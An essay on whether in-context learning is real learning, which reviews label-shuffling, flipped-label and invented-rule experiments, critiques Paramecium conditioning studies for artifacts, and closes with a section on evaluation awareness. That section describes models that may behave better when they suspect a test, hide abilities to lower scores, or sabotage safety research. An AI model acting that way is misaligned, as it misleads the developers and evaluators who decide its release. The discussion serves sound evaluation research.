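
Suppose a model labels 50% of new reviews correctly with no examples, 72% with shuffled labels and 80% with correct labels. A tester who had run only the no-example control would attribute the whole 30-point gain to learning. But 22 of those points remain when the labels are shuffled, so they must come from topic, format or recognition, and only 8 depend on which label goes with which review. The tester should also fix the wording of the prompts in advance, because picking the best-scoring prompt afterwards would inflate the gain.

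### How much random labels hurt

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found that pairing each input with its correct label hardly mattered. They gave six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion weights, 16 examples at a time from up to 26 datasets, then replaced the labels with random ones. Scores fell by 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks. Even when every label was wrong, some models kept more than 90% of the improvement that correct examples brought.

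Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered them by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups tested. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. With only inputs or only labels, models scored about as low as with no examples, or lower. Min and colleagues concluded that language models "do not learn new tasks at test time" if learning means capturing how inputs correspond to labels. They allowed that the models do learn under a broader definition that includes adapting to the topic and format.

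A theoretical result from the following year seemed to agree. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) assumed that a model's training text is a mixture of hidden tasks and proved that a prompt can then teach these tasks efficiently. In their analysis, the model mostly identifies the task and learns little that is new. The proof concerns tasks that were already in the training mixture, which makes this result less surprising.

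Min's own data also contained warning signs. One model, GPT-J, lost nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial sentences, a drop that does not show in the averages. On many of the classification datasets, several models were not reliably better than guessing even with correct labels, so shuffling the labels could do little to lower their scores.

Pan and colleagues found that the small gap came partly from using small models and few examples. They tested three families of models on 16 classification datasets. With random labels, the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, already beat guessing by about 10 points after eight examples, but larger models and longer prompts did hardly any better. With correct labels, scores rose with model size, so the gap widened.

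In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) tried every number of examples from none to the most that would fit in the prompt, on nine tasks, and measured the probability that each model assigned to the correct label. Accuracy records only whether the correct label was the most probable. If its probability drops from 90% to 60%, accuracy stays the same even though the examples have affected the model. For the largest LLaMA-2 model on film reviews, random labels lowered the average logarithm of this probability by 0.51, which means the typical probability fell by about 40%.

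When a model could do the task at all, random labels almost always made it significantly worse. Kossen and colleagues suggest that Min's group underestimated the effect because it did not look at probabilities, stopped at 16 examples, tested only one model with more than 20 billion weights and included tasks on which the models were close to guessing. Their explanation is convincing, especially as Pan's results independently show that model size and the number of examples matter.

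Min's conclusion still seems to fit some newer models. *When Demonstrations Fail*, a 2026 paper on models that take sound as input, reports that shuffling the labels did not make two such models less likely to answer in the requested format. On tasks with only two or four possible labels, the models relied largely on the label words and hardly used the sound clips paired with them.

### When shuffled labels mislead the model

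The 8 points in the invented example measure the benefit of correct pairing only if shuffled labels are merely uninformative, but they may also make the model's answers worse. Kossen and colleagues point out that a capable model might detect that the answers in the prompt are random and imitate them by answering at random.

If this lowers the model's score by 5 points, shuffled examples that did no harm would have produced 77%. Correct pairing would then add only 3 points to what the model gets from topic, format and recognition. The other 5 points of the measured difference would come from the control lowering the score. Learned safety similarly exaggerates the effect of pairing in experiments that use explicitly unpaired controls.

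There is some evidence that this happens. In Kossen's experiments, random labels sometimes lowered the accuracy of LLaMA models towards the level of guessing, although models generally beat guessing on these tasks with no examples. Uninformative labels should not have lowered accuracy. A tester can check for this effect by adding more shuffled examples and seeing whether the score falls.

Even a distorted gap shows that the pairing matters, because wrong pairs could not mislead a model that ignored the pairing. But the gap can't show how much the model learned from the correct pairs.

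In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) avoided much of this problem by keeping the labels correct and replacing words in the inputs. In one version, they always replaced a given word with the same unrelated word, so every "school" became "apple". In the other, they replaced it with a random word each time. Both prompts read like nonsense, but only the consistent one contains a code that a model could work out. With 20 examples, Llama 3.1 8B classified 72.3% of Amazon reviews correctly with consistent replacements and 64.7% with random ones. With 50 examples, the gap grew to 10 points.

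On other tasks the gap was often only a point or two, and occasionally there was none. It was no larger in a version of Llama with 70 billion weights. The gap also doesn't prove that the models worked out which words had been replaced by which. If "love" always becomes "today", a model might learn that "today" appears in positive reviews without ever connecting it with "love". That would still be learning from the pairing, though, and inconsistent substitution would prevent it.

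### Flipped labels and the pull of prior knowledge

Flipping every label tests a different ability than shuffling the labels does. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, a 2025 paper, explains that the tester still expects the normal answer when the labels are random, but expects the model to follow the reversed labels when they are flipped. To do that, the model must both learn the reversal from the examples and override the normal meanings of "positive" and "negative". If it fails, the tester cannot tell which of the two it failed to do.

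The best-known experiment with flipped labels is by Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. They gave each model 16 examples per label and marked its answers against the true labels, so a model that followed flipped examples would score below 50%. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with all labels flipped. Reversing every answer would have given 9.7%. Small models hardly changed their answers, and the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy fell only to chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override prior knowledge emerges as models get larger.

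They also compared Google's PaLM models with versions given extra training in following instructions. The extra training made the models better at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar" but worse at following flipped ones. With every label flipped, the instruction-trained models never scored clearly below chance, while one of the original models fell to 31% accuracy. If both tests measured the ability to learn from pairing, the extra training should have made the models better at both or worse at both.

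Kossen and colleagues dispute the conclusion about size. Their results don't support the claim that large models can override what they learned in training, or the claim that small models ignore flipped labels. The models they tested often learned the flipped labels well enough to beat guessing, but their predictions remained less certain than with normal labels, and adding examples did not close the gap. Prompts that explained the flip helped only at first.

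Later work on small models is also mixed. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled 92.5% of film reviews correctly after eight correctly labelled examples and 47.4% after eight with flipped labels. A model that ignored the flipped labels would have stayed near 90%, and one that followed them fully would have scored below 10%, so this one ended up about halfway. Krishna Kumar nevertheless takes the result as decisive evidence that prompts cannot reverse the meaning of labels in models of this size. The paper's main measure, a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, provides no further evidence, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and its flipped version, which is impossible.

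*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, also from 2025, likewise found that prompting alone works very poorly with flipped labels. Yet in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, every model, including two with little more than a billion weights, learned flipped versions of tasks about a supplied text. These results are easier to reconcile if flipped-label tests measure the strength of the examples relative to the model's prior knowledge, because the strength of that knowledge will vary from task to task.

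### Labels without meaning and rules without precedent

Meaningless labels remove most of this contest. If good reviews are labelled "foo" and bad ones "bar", the model can do better than chance only by using the pairing of reviews and labels in the prompt. Pan and colleagues also reassigned the labels for every prompt, because they found that even the digit 0 was associated with "negative". Small models did poorly on this test, but with 16 examples the largest GPT-3 and OPT models scored as well as they did with ordinary labels. Wei's group saw a similar jump on two harder tasks, where early versions of OpenAI's Codex did no better than chance and a later one scored above 80%.

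These models may have had little to learn from their prompts. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, a 2026 paper, notes that a model cannot have memorised an arbitrary mapping of this kind. But if the model recognises film reviews and assumes that the two labels stand for good and bad, it can work out which is which from one clear example, and everything else comes from training. Fang and colleagues raise this objection to using meaningless labels. Pan and colleagues concede that mapping new labels back to familiar concepts could count as an advanced form of task recognition.

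A stricter test needs a rule that training could not have supplied. Kossen and colleagues used private messages between two of the paper's authors and had the models identify the writer of each one. Almost all the models did better than guessing. A model may have learned in training that people have different writing styles, but it could learn how these two people write only from the examples.

In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) invented a rule about pairs of numbers between 0 and 99. Each pair is a point on a square grid, and a straight line divides the points labelled "Baz" from those labelled "Rud". Llama3-8B learned from up to 200 examples per label to classify points it had not seen. It did better when the line was horizontal, vertical or diagonal than at other angles. A diagonal line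 divides the pairs by which number is larger, so familiar ideas were helping even with an invented rule.

When the "Baz" and "Rud" examples strictly alternated, the model ignored the numbers and gave every new point the label that was next in turn. A *Paramecium* could have been doing something similar in Hennessey's experiment with two alternating tones. Longer and less regular patterns had little or no effect on the model.

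Another possible explanation is that the model depends on the pairing only because it copies the label of the most similar example, which components called induction heads help it do. *From Copying to Composition*, a 2026 paper, uses a test in which copying and applying the rule give different answers. Each prompt uses invented word endings for the values of two features. The model sees three of the four combinations and has to produce the fourth on a new word. In one prompt, the rule gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the closest example gives "wug-or-um". The words and endings are new each time, so the model cannot recall the answer from training.

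### How robust the learning is

In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025), de Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral and Phi-3.5 on nine puzzles, most written in artificial symbols, and collected 1.89 million predictions per model. One puzzle was to decide whether a string of digits contained an even number of zeros, and another was to check a route through a maze.

The paper takes its definition of learning from computational learning theory. Having seen examples from one source, a learner must satisfy

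P(error rate on new data ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

for new data from any source, where ε and δ are chosen limits below one half. The definition does not restrict how the learner stores what it has learned, so de Wynter argues that in-context learning can qualify. Whether a given model does is a matter for experiment.

The models did learn from the examples. Average accuracy tended to be highest with 50 to 100 examples, far more than testers usually provide. On the task of finding a fixed pattern in a string, it reached 94%, and a model could expect at most 95% because de Wynter had deliberately mislabelled 5% of the data. With enough examples, even replacing the instructions with random words made little difference, so the models must have got much of their information from the examples.

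But average accuracy peaked at only 61% for deciding whether one string was the reverse of another, and at 63% for checking a complete route through a maze. Simple machine-learning methods such as decision trees beat the models' average on about half the tasks. Accuracy also fell as the test data became less like the examples, and it fell most when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o did at least as well on average when every example was labeled "no" as it did with the usual mix of labels. This is some evidence against the idea that it inferred the rule by comparing the two kinds of example, although most prompts also described the task in words.

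De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a real but fragile form of learning, which seems fair for these models. Niu and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude in *Illusion or Algorithm?* that it goes beyond memorising the training text but is not an independent symbolic algorithm. However, De Wynter's definition of learning is very demanding, since researchers don't require a *Paramecium* to cope with every kind of sound before crediting it with learning about one tone.

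### Current models

De Wynter left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and expected them to do better. Current models are good at picking up arbitrary rules, at least when they work on a computer. *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 160 tasks built around made-up rules, such as which letter case to use in a notice. Each task has three versions with the same goal and starting point but different rules, so a model that followed its default behavior could satisfy the rules of at most one version.

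The model gets the rule either as text or as a video of someone applying it. Following a written rule is closer to obeying an instruction than to learning from examples. The videos never state the rule, so the model has to infer it. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 82% of the computer tasks with either kind of prompt, and GPT-6 Astra completed 76% with text and 77% with video. Without the rule, the success rate was at most 8%. The computer tests used new instances of each task, so repeating the demonstrator's clicks would not have been enough.

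GPT-6 Astra succeeded under all three rules on only 38% of the computer tasks. A model with a 76% chance of success under each rule would succeed under all three 44% of the time if its failures were independent. Most of the drop from 76% to 38% may therefore come from having to succeed three times.

Both models completed only about a quarter of the tasks that involved controlling a simulated robot. The score is a poor guide to learning here because knowing the rules was clearly not the main difficulty. GPT-6 Astra answered 98% of the questions about the robot rules correctly but completed only 20% of the tasks. Other current models did much worse even on the computer tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example, completed 24% of them with text and 15% with video.

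### Learning that vanishes with the prompt

If the tester deletes the examples, the model answers as it did before they were added. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, a 2026 paper, therefore calls in-context learning "ephemeral and memoryless", in contrast to methods that keep updating the weights. On this view the model is a fixed function of its input and examples change only the input, so the model doesn't learn from them, just as a calculator doesn't learn from a new sum.

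The examples in a prompt can change how a model classifies the same pair of numbers, whereas earlier sums don't change how a calculator adds. The examples also change something inside the model, because as it processes the prompt it produces activations, temporary internal values that carry information from the examples to the answer.

Confavreux and colleagues compared the two kinds of change directly. They trained Llama3-8B on the "Baz" and "Rud" examples by fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights, and found that it classified new points about as accurately as when it had the same examples in its prompt. The internal representations differed a good deal, but since the model applied the rule about equally well in both cases, it would be odd to say that it had learned the rule in only one.

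The objection is right about persistence, which Brette's definition requires. Hennessey's cells would be less impressive if they had lost the response as soon as the session ended. A model with examples in its prompt is like a student taking an open-book exam, but a student who uses worked examples to solve a new problem has inferred something from them, whether or not they remember it the next day. Testers can check for this inference with shuffled labels and invented rules. If they find it, they can call it learning, as long as they also state that it lasts only as long as the prompt.

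## Artifacts of the apparatus in Paramecium experiments

Like the examples in a model's prompt, the bacteria that Beatrice Gelber used to train *Paramecium* may still have been there during the test. One way to check for such artifacts is to list everything that training changed besides the cells' experience, then find out whether any item on the list could produce the result without learning. (For a language model, the list would include the format of the benchmark questions.)

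### Gelber's wire experiments

Gelber began this work as a doctoral student at Indiana University. Her abstract in the Indiana Academy of Science's *Psychology* describes the two experiments she published in full in 1952. Each used 12 cultures of about 128 *Paramecium aurelia*, matched in pairs so that heredity and environment were as similar as possible.

In the first experiment, Gelber trained six cultures of hungry cells and left six paired cultures alone. She lowered a platinum wire into each trained culture 40 times, for 15 seconds at a time, with 25 seconds between dips. Before every third dip, she wiped a very small amount of bacteria onto the wire. Training took about 27 minutes, and the baited wire was in the fluid for a little over three minutes of that time. To test the cells, she lowered a sterile wire into each culture and counted the cells clinging to it after three minutes.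 More cells clung in the trained cultures than in the untrained ones.

In the second experiment, Gelber gave six cultures the same 40 dips but never put bacteria on the wire. These cultures did no better than their untrained partners, so getting used to the wire was not enough to explain the earlier result.

The difference between the baited cultures and their untrained partners was significant at almost the 0.005 level, and the difference between the baited and bare-wire cultures at better than the 0.01 level. The abstract does not give the average counts. All the cells in a dish share its fluid, so Gelber should have treated each culture as one observation. If she did, a level near 0.005 implies a gap of about two standard deviations, which is a large effect. The comparison with the bare-wire cultures is a little weaker than it looks because they belonged to a separate experiment, though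 each experiment had its own untrained cultures.

Gelber later moved to the University of Chicago and studied how long the effect lasted. According to Gershman and colleagues, she still found it three hours after training if she spaced the trials out, but not if she bunched them together. In later work it lasted up to 12 hours, and the response was sometimes stronger after a moderate delay than at first.

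### What else the training changed

The table lists the main differences between Gelber's baited cultures and her untrained ones.

| What training changed | Did the bare-wire cultures share it? | How it could make more cells cling | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated disturbance by the wire | Yes | Agitated cells might bump into the wire more often | Dip a bare wire |
| Bacteria in the fluid | No | Cells stay where there is food | Move trained cells to fresh fluid |
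| Carbon dioxide and other products of the bacteria | No | Cells tend to stay in weak acid | Put untrained cells in the trained cells' fluid |
| Food inside the cells | No | Fed cells may swim less and stick more | Feed other cells as much, but not at the wire |
| A crowd already near the wire | Probably not | The cells' own carbon dioxide keeps others there | Test cells one at a time |
| Cell division and reorganisation of the nucleus | Not to the same extent | Cells at another stage of life may behave differently | Count divisions and limit the food |
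| The relation between wire and food | No | The cells learn that the wire means food | Give wire and food at unrelated times |

Gelber dealt with the first item by using a bare wire, and she took care over cell division. Her main problem was that she had no cultures that got bacteria without the wire. One control group got only the wire and the other got neither, so any effect of bacteria on *Paramecium* could explain her result.

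Carbon dioxide is a serious candidate because it makes water slightly acidic, and weak acid can trap *Paramecium* cells that wander into it by chance. Brette describes how a cell swims into a drop of weak acid without reacting, then gives the avoiding reaction when it reaches the edge, which turns it back into the drop. *Paramecium* also produces carbon dioxide, so once enough cells have gathered around a baited wire, their own respiration could help hold the group together after the wire has gone.

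Clinging is also a poor sign of memory in this species. A *Paramecium* normally backs away from a smooth solid such as glass, but it may stall against a decaying plant or a piece of cloth. The cilia touching the object stop moving while those around the mouth keep beating, and the cell can feed in this position. A cell that clings to a wire may therefore be feeding, or still be in a state caused by feeding.

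### Jensen's bacteria and Gelber's replies

Donald Jensen argued in 1957 that the bacteria made the cells more inclined to attach to surfaces, possibly by releasing carbon dioxide or carbonic acid. Science News referred to the gas in a headline that February, *"Learning" in Paramecia Due to Soda Water Gas* (1957). Jensen added bacteria to a culture, without using a wire, and found that more cells attached to the bottom of the slide. Gelber could not reproduce the result.

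Gershman and colleagues add that Gelber's wire touched the bottom of the slide. If bacteria made cells stick to surfaces, the cells should have stuck to the slide too, which would have worked against her effect. This objection is weak, because if twice as many cells stick overall, the numbers on the slide and on the wire can both go up.

Jensen also sampled the fluid after training. He found many bacteria near the wire and far fewer away from it, so Gelber's cells might just have been gathering where there was food. Gelber replied that she routinely stirred the fluid between trials and still got her effect. *Retention of a Brightness Discrimination Task in Paramecia, P. caudatum* (Mingee, 2013) reports that Jensen then tested this by swirling the fluid gently, as Gelber had done, and that the bacteria stayed near where the wire had gone in.

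Gelber had two good answers to this. Jensen had used concentrations of bacteria several orders of magnitude higher than hers, so he could expect to find far more left over. He had also put the bacteria in distilled water instead of culture fluid. She compared this to measuring how much steak is left on a plate in an empty room, when the question was how much would be left "with a hungry dog present".

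Jensen's measurements therefore show that a wire can leave bacteria behind, but they are weak evidence of how much food was left in Gelber's dishes. It would have been more useful to count the bacteria in Gelber's own fluid, near the wire and away from it, just before the final test.

Gelber also reported that, after training, a wire with food (bacteria) drew a stronger response than food alone. Gershman and colleagues take this as evidence that the wire added something beyond the effect of the food. It may have, but a wire also gives cells an extra surface to cling to, whether or not they have learned anything about it. The same comparison in untrained cells would show how much of the difference came from training.

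### What stirring did

Katz and Deterline repeated Gelber's experiment in 1958 and got similar results. But when they stirred the culture vigorously immediately after the last training trial and tested the cells again, the response to the wire disappeared. They concluded that Jensen had been right, and that stirring had scattered the leftover bacteria that were attracting the cells.

Gershman and colleagues think that stirring instead broke the contingency between wire and food. It spread the bacteria through the dish, so a cell was as likely to find food away from the wire as near it. If so, we would expect cells that had learned to respond to the wire to lose that response.

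The contingency explanation has two problems. Experiments that degrade a contingency normally expose the animal to many unsignalled rewards, but these cells were stirred once, just before a test, so they would have had to unlearn the connection very quickly. More importantly, stirring can spread food around the dish only if there is food left. The explanation therefore depends on the leftover bacteria that Jensen said were there, and if there were enough of them for the cells to learn something new, there were probably enough to attract the cells in the first place.

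It is also hard to reconcile with Gelber's defence. She stirred between trials throughout training, and her cells still responded to the wire. If stirring had spread enough food to break the contingency, her cells should not have learned. If it spread too little food to do that, because she used so few bacteria, then stirring a similar amount could not have broken the contingency for Katz and Deterline either. They may have stirred harder or used more bacteria, but then their result tells us less about her experiment.

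James McConnell, who worked on learning in flatworms, objected that Katz and Deterline had not controlled for the effects of stirring. In a passage that Gershman and colleagues quote, he wrote that even an overtrained rat might not run its maze if it had been "well shaken" just beforehand.

This was a joke, but the physiology supports it. According to Brette, shaking a tube of *Paramecium* makes the cells swim faster, and the effect can last for several minutes. Cells that have just been stirred may therefore be moving too fast to settle on a wire, regardless of what they have learned or what is in the water. Katz and Deterline could have waited until the cells were swimming normally again. Scattered bacteria would not have gathered back around the wire by then, but a memory that lasts for three hours should have survived. Without that delay, the stirring result is poor evidence for either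 side.

Mingee describes another control from the same study, in which cells met a bare wire first and bacteria afterwards. The cells gathered near the bacteria without any training. Gelber could have accepted this result, since she never doubted that *Paramecium* goes to food. The disagreement was over whether her procedure left enough food behind to attract the cells. Katz and Deterline also counted the cells near the wire instead of only those attached to it, and leftover food would probably affect the count of nearby cells more than the count of attached ones.

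### Light and dark

If the cells had learned to approach the wire, they must have been able to detect it. In 1956 Gelber reported that trained cells did not respond to the wire in the dark. Gershman and colleagues infer that the cells used light to find it, and Brette suggests that its shadow or reflection might have attracted them. Gelber's result counts against Jensen's explanation, because bacteria and carbon dioxide should attract cells just as well in the dark.

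But Katz and Deterline ran the whole experiment in the dark, including the training, and reproduced Gelber's main findings. Their cells could not have seen the wire. Gershman and colleagues discuss the stirring test at length but do not mention this result, though it is a much more serious problem for their view.

The two findings do not quite contradict each other. Gelber trained her cells in the light and tested them in the dark, while Katz and Deterline kept theirs in the dark throughout. Perhaps any sudden change of lighting disrupts clinging for a while. *Paramecium* also avoids bright light, so removing the light might have changed how many cells came close enough to the wire to touch it. To separate these possibilities, one would need to train some cells in the light and some in the dark, then test half of each group in each condition.

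The experiment in complete darkness should probably carry the most weight in this dispute, because it produced the effect without the signal that the cells had supposedly learned to use. Gelber's dark test shows only that the effect can disappear when the lighting changes, which could happen for many reasons. But even in complete darkness, a cell that swam into the wire by chance might recognise it by touch and stay. The complete-darkness experiment is therefore strong evidence against learning to approach a visible wire, but weaker evidence against learning to cling to one.

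Brette's explanation, that feeding leaves the cells sluggish and sticky, has an advantage over Jensen's because it requires only that the cells have eaten, regardless of how many bacteria were left in the fluid. It also explains why the effect appeared in the dark and why the bare-wire cultures did not show it.

Feeding explains Gelber's later results less well. A meal would have to keep affecting the cells for up to 12 hours, and do so after spaced training but not after bunched training. That is possible, since spaced training takes longer and gives both cells and bacteria more time to grow. The response also increased after a delay, which is odd if the effect of a meal should be wearing off, although living bacteria can multiply. On balance, feeding seems a more likely explanation than conditioning, but not by enough to dismiss Gelber's results. Gershman and colleagues go too far in calling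 them a convincing demonstration.

### Getting out of a tube

Tube escape experiments have had a similar history. In 1940 French lowered a thin tube into a drop containing a single *Paramecium*, which was drawn up into the tube. At first the cell went back and forth many times and took about 30 seconds to get out at the bottom. After a few trials it took about 15 seconds, and soon it would take "one long dive to the bottom". The improvement lasts at least two hours. Several researchers have reproduced it, so the question is what causes it.

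French had not cleaned the tube between trials. Applewhite and Gardner suspected in 1973 that something was building up inside it and changing how the cells swam. When they used clean tubes, they found no improvement. But in an earlier study, several cells had gone through the same tube, and all had improved in the same way. If a residue made escape easier, the later cells should have escaped more easily from their first trial.

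Hennessey and colleagues, whose laboratory later ran the tone experiment, tested more of the possible artifacts on the list. They report that the improvement was not related to the time spent in the drop or the tube, the width of the tube, the interval between trials, or the acidity or temperature of the fluid. These careful tests rule out many artifacts, but they do not show that the cells had learned to escape, because no one can be sure that the list is complete.

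A cell that has learned how to escape from a tube should head for the exit, wherever it is. In 1994, Hinkle and Wood had *Stentor* escape from the upper end of the tube, but the cells still swam downwards more often with practice. Other work on *Stentor* found an improvement only in vertical tubes. In horizontal tubes, the cells got out quickly from the first trial, leaving little room for improvement.

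Both results suggest that the cells were changing how they responded to gravity. Brette's explanation for *Paramecium*, which he calls speculative, doesn't require any cell to connect swimming down with getting free. These cells normally swim upwards, so they get stuck near the top of a vertical tube. If long confinement suppresses this tendency, they will drift down and out of the tube, and they will do so sooner the next time if the suppression lasts.

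There is independent evidence that confinement changes how *Paramecium* swims. A cell trapped in a narrow dead end repeatedly backs away from the wall and returns to it. After about a minute, its backward runs suddenly become several millimetres long, which may be enough to get it out. This change happens before the cell's first escape, so escaping can't have caused it.

Moving the exit was more informative than cleaning the tube because it changed what a cell had to do to succeed. But evidence from *Stentor* may not carry over to *Paramecium*, so someone would have to repeat the test on *Paramecium*, with the exit at the top, before ruling out learning in those cells.

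### Training with light and current

Armus and colleagues at the University of Toledo trained some cells with pulses of current in the light half of a trough and others with pulses in the dark half. They ran several good controls, but none ruled out Brette's explanation that the cells had just got used to the light.

Each cell in one group was yoked to a trained cell, so both got pulses at the same moments, wherever the yoked cell was in the trough. The yoked cells behaved like cells that had received no current, so the current itself, or a substance building up at the electrode, was unlikely to explain the result. But yoking didn't ensure that the two groups got the same amount of light. If the trained cells spent longer in the light, they had more time to adapt to it.

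The researchers also worried that cells might secrete something in the half where they received the current, and later stay there because of it. So they swapped the light and dark halves before the test. The trained cells went to the half that now had the brightness they had been trained in. Armus told the University of Toledo that cells trained in the dark half "associate the dark with the reward."

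Swapping the light and dark halves rules out a secretion, which would have stayed where it was. Adaptation remains possible, because a cell that has stopped avoiding light will tolerate it on either side. Cells that follow the dark half to its new place are behaving as untrained *Paramecium* do.

*Paramecium Learning* (Alipour, Dorvash and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment but separated the cells trained in the light from those trained in the dark, which Armus's group had pooled. Each cell had seven training trials and three test trials of 90 seconds. During the tests, untrained cells spent an average of 105 of the 270 seconds in the light, or 39%. Cells that had received current in the light spent 153 seconds there, or about 56%. Current in the dark half had no such effect. Those cells had room to improve, since untrained cells spent only 61% of their time in the dark. Pooling the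 two groups still made it look as if trained cells in general had learned.

If cells could associate brightness with current, training should have worked in both halves. Adaptation to light would produce an effect only in the lighted half. It would also make the cells indifferent to light rather than attracted to it, so they should spend about half of the 270 seconds there. They spent 153 seconds there, only about 1.4 standard errors above the expected 135, which fits indifference well.

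Alipour and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their results support associative learning. Yet they propose that a chemical messenger, cyclic AMP, builds up while the cell is in the light and makes it swim faster everywhere, so that it no longer leaves the light sooner than the dark. If so, anything that kept a cell in the light for long enough should have the same effect. A simple check would be to keep cells in a fully lit trough, without any current, for as long as the trained cells spent in the light, and then test them.

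They also noticed that the untrained cells in Armus's original data spent only about 30 seconds of each 90-second trial on their "correct" side. These cells should have averaged 45 seconds, because the light half counted as correct for half of them and the dark half for the rest. The whole difference between trained and untrained cells fell within this 15-second shortfall, so it may have come from an unusual control group.

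Mingee's replication has a different flaw. She wanted to know how long the cells remembered their training, so she kept only those trained cells that had spent more time on the correct side at the end of training than at the start. This and two other exclusions left 111 of 306 cells in her first experiment. She did not select the untrained cells this way. Some cells will drift towards the correct side by chance, and keeping only those will make the trained group appear to have learned even if none of them did.

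When tested immediately after training, the trained cells did better than the controls, but Mingee found that the effect was gone within a minute. A cell that ends training on the correct side also begins an immediate test there. Hennessey's cells, by contrast, still showed some effect of training after a day.

### An experiment that would decide the Gelber case

Gershman told The Scientist in 2021 that his laboratory had *Paramecium* experiments planned. To settle the argument about Gelber, an experiment would have to distinguish changes in the cells from changes in their fluid, and then distinguish the effect of pairing the wire with food from the effect of the food alone.

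A simple experiment could test whether leftover bacteria or a change inside the cells caused the clinging. After training, the experimenter would rinse the cells and move some to fresh fluid, then put untrained cells into the fluid the trained cells had left. Each group would be tested with a new, clean wire. The untrained cells should cling if bacteria in the fluid were the cause, while the trained cells should cling if something had changed inside them. Moving cells disturbs them, so all the groups should rest for perhaps an hour before the test, well within the three hours that Gelber claimed the effect lasts after spaced training.

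The second part needs a group that gets the same number of dips and the same amount of bacteria, but at unrelated times. This is harder than presenting tones and shocks at random, because food stays in the water after the wire is removed. A slow current of fresh fluid could wash the food away between trials, but *Paramecium* turns to face a current, so every group would need the same flow. The experimenter should also check that the groups ate equal amounts, for example by counting food vacuoles, the compartments in which the cell digests food.

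The table shows what each explanation predicts, compared with untrained cells in fresh fluid.

| Explanation | Trained cells in fresh fluid | Untrained cells in the trained cells' fluid | Cells given wire and food at unrelated times, then fresh fluid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria or their products in the fluid | No extra clinging | Extra clinging | No extra clinging |
| Lasting effects of feeding | Extra clinging | Little or none | As much as in trained cells |
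| Learning that the wire means food | Extra clinging | None | Less than in trained cells |

More than one explanation could be true, in which case the comparison between the first and last columns matters most. Running the whole experiment in both light and darkness would also help show what the cells were detecting.

Six cultures per group would be too few, because the part of Gelber's effect that depends on pairing may be much smaller than the whole effect. A 90% chance of detecting an effect half the size of hers at the 1% significance level would require a little over 30 separately trained cultures in each group. Adding more cells to each dish would not replace adding cultures, because cells in the same dish share the same fluid and crowding.

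Some trained cells should also stay in their original dishes for a test like Gelber's. If they cling to the wire and none of the cells in fresh fluid do, Jensen was right about the bacteria. If the trained cells in fresh fluid cling no more than cells that had wire and food at unrelated times, but both groups cling more than untrained cells, Brette is right about feeding. If the trained cells in fresh fluid cling more than both of those other groups, Gelber was right.

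## Testing whether a language model can tell a test from real use

Gelber's trained cells differed from the untrained ones in both their experience and the fluid around them, and nobody has fully separated the effects of the two. Research on evaluation awareness has a similar problem. Test questions often come with four lettered options or a neatly worded sum, so they tend to look different from the messages people send to a chatbot. A model that can sort tests from real use may therefore be recognising only the layout.

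Whether a model can tell a test from real use matters because developers decide whether to release it partly from how it behaves in tests. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, it will look safer than it is. A model that suspects a test can also hide an ability, which lowers its score, or behave worse because it thinks its actions have no real consequences.

### Four claims under one name

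Suppose a model working as an office assistant finds a file of passwords that it has no reason to open. The firm is called Example Corp, the sort of name that test writers invent. The model may react to this cue, its activations may represent something like "this is a test", it may state the suspicion in its reasoning, and it may leave the file alone because of that suspicion. Researchers use "evaluation awareness" for all four, but a model can show some of them without the others. For example, a model that never opens such files would leave this one alone whether or not it suspected a test.

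| Claim | How testers check it | What can look the same |
|---|---|---|
| The model detects cues of a test | Ask it to sort tests from real use | It sorts by layout, topic or writing style |
| It represents "this is a test" | Train a classifier on its activations | The classifier picks up the layout or the source of the prompts |
| It says so | Read its reasoning and answers | It voices the same suspicion just as often in real use |
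| It acts differently because of it | Change only the cues and compare its actions | The cues make it more careful in general |

### Ability and inclination

The first large measurements covered only the first row. In 2024 Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which includes questions about whether a short text comes from a test or from real use. In 2025 Needham and colleagues asked nine leading models the same question about 1,000 longer transcripts from 61 sources.

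Researchers usually score such answers with a measure called AUROC. Take one test and one real conversation at random, and compare how test-like the model rates them. Then

AUROC = P(the test gets the higher rating) + ½ P(the ratings are equal).

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Needham's best result was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts of models working as agents.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated this work and separated capability from propensity, which earlier discussion had often blurred. Capability is whether a model can tell a test from real use when asked, and propensity is whether it considers the question without being asked and acts on its answer. A model could score 0.95 on capability without ever considering the question during its work. Li and colleagues measured only capability because they think methods for measuring propensity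 are still immature.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, needs to know both whether a model can tell that it is being tested and whether it acts on that. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory to see whether the models would sabotage safety research. A model that doesn't sabotage the research is less reassuring if it could tell that the laboratory was simulated, and less reassuring still if it tends to act on such suspicions.

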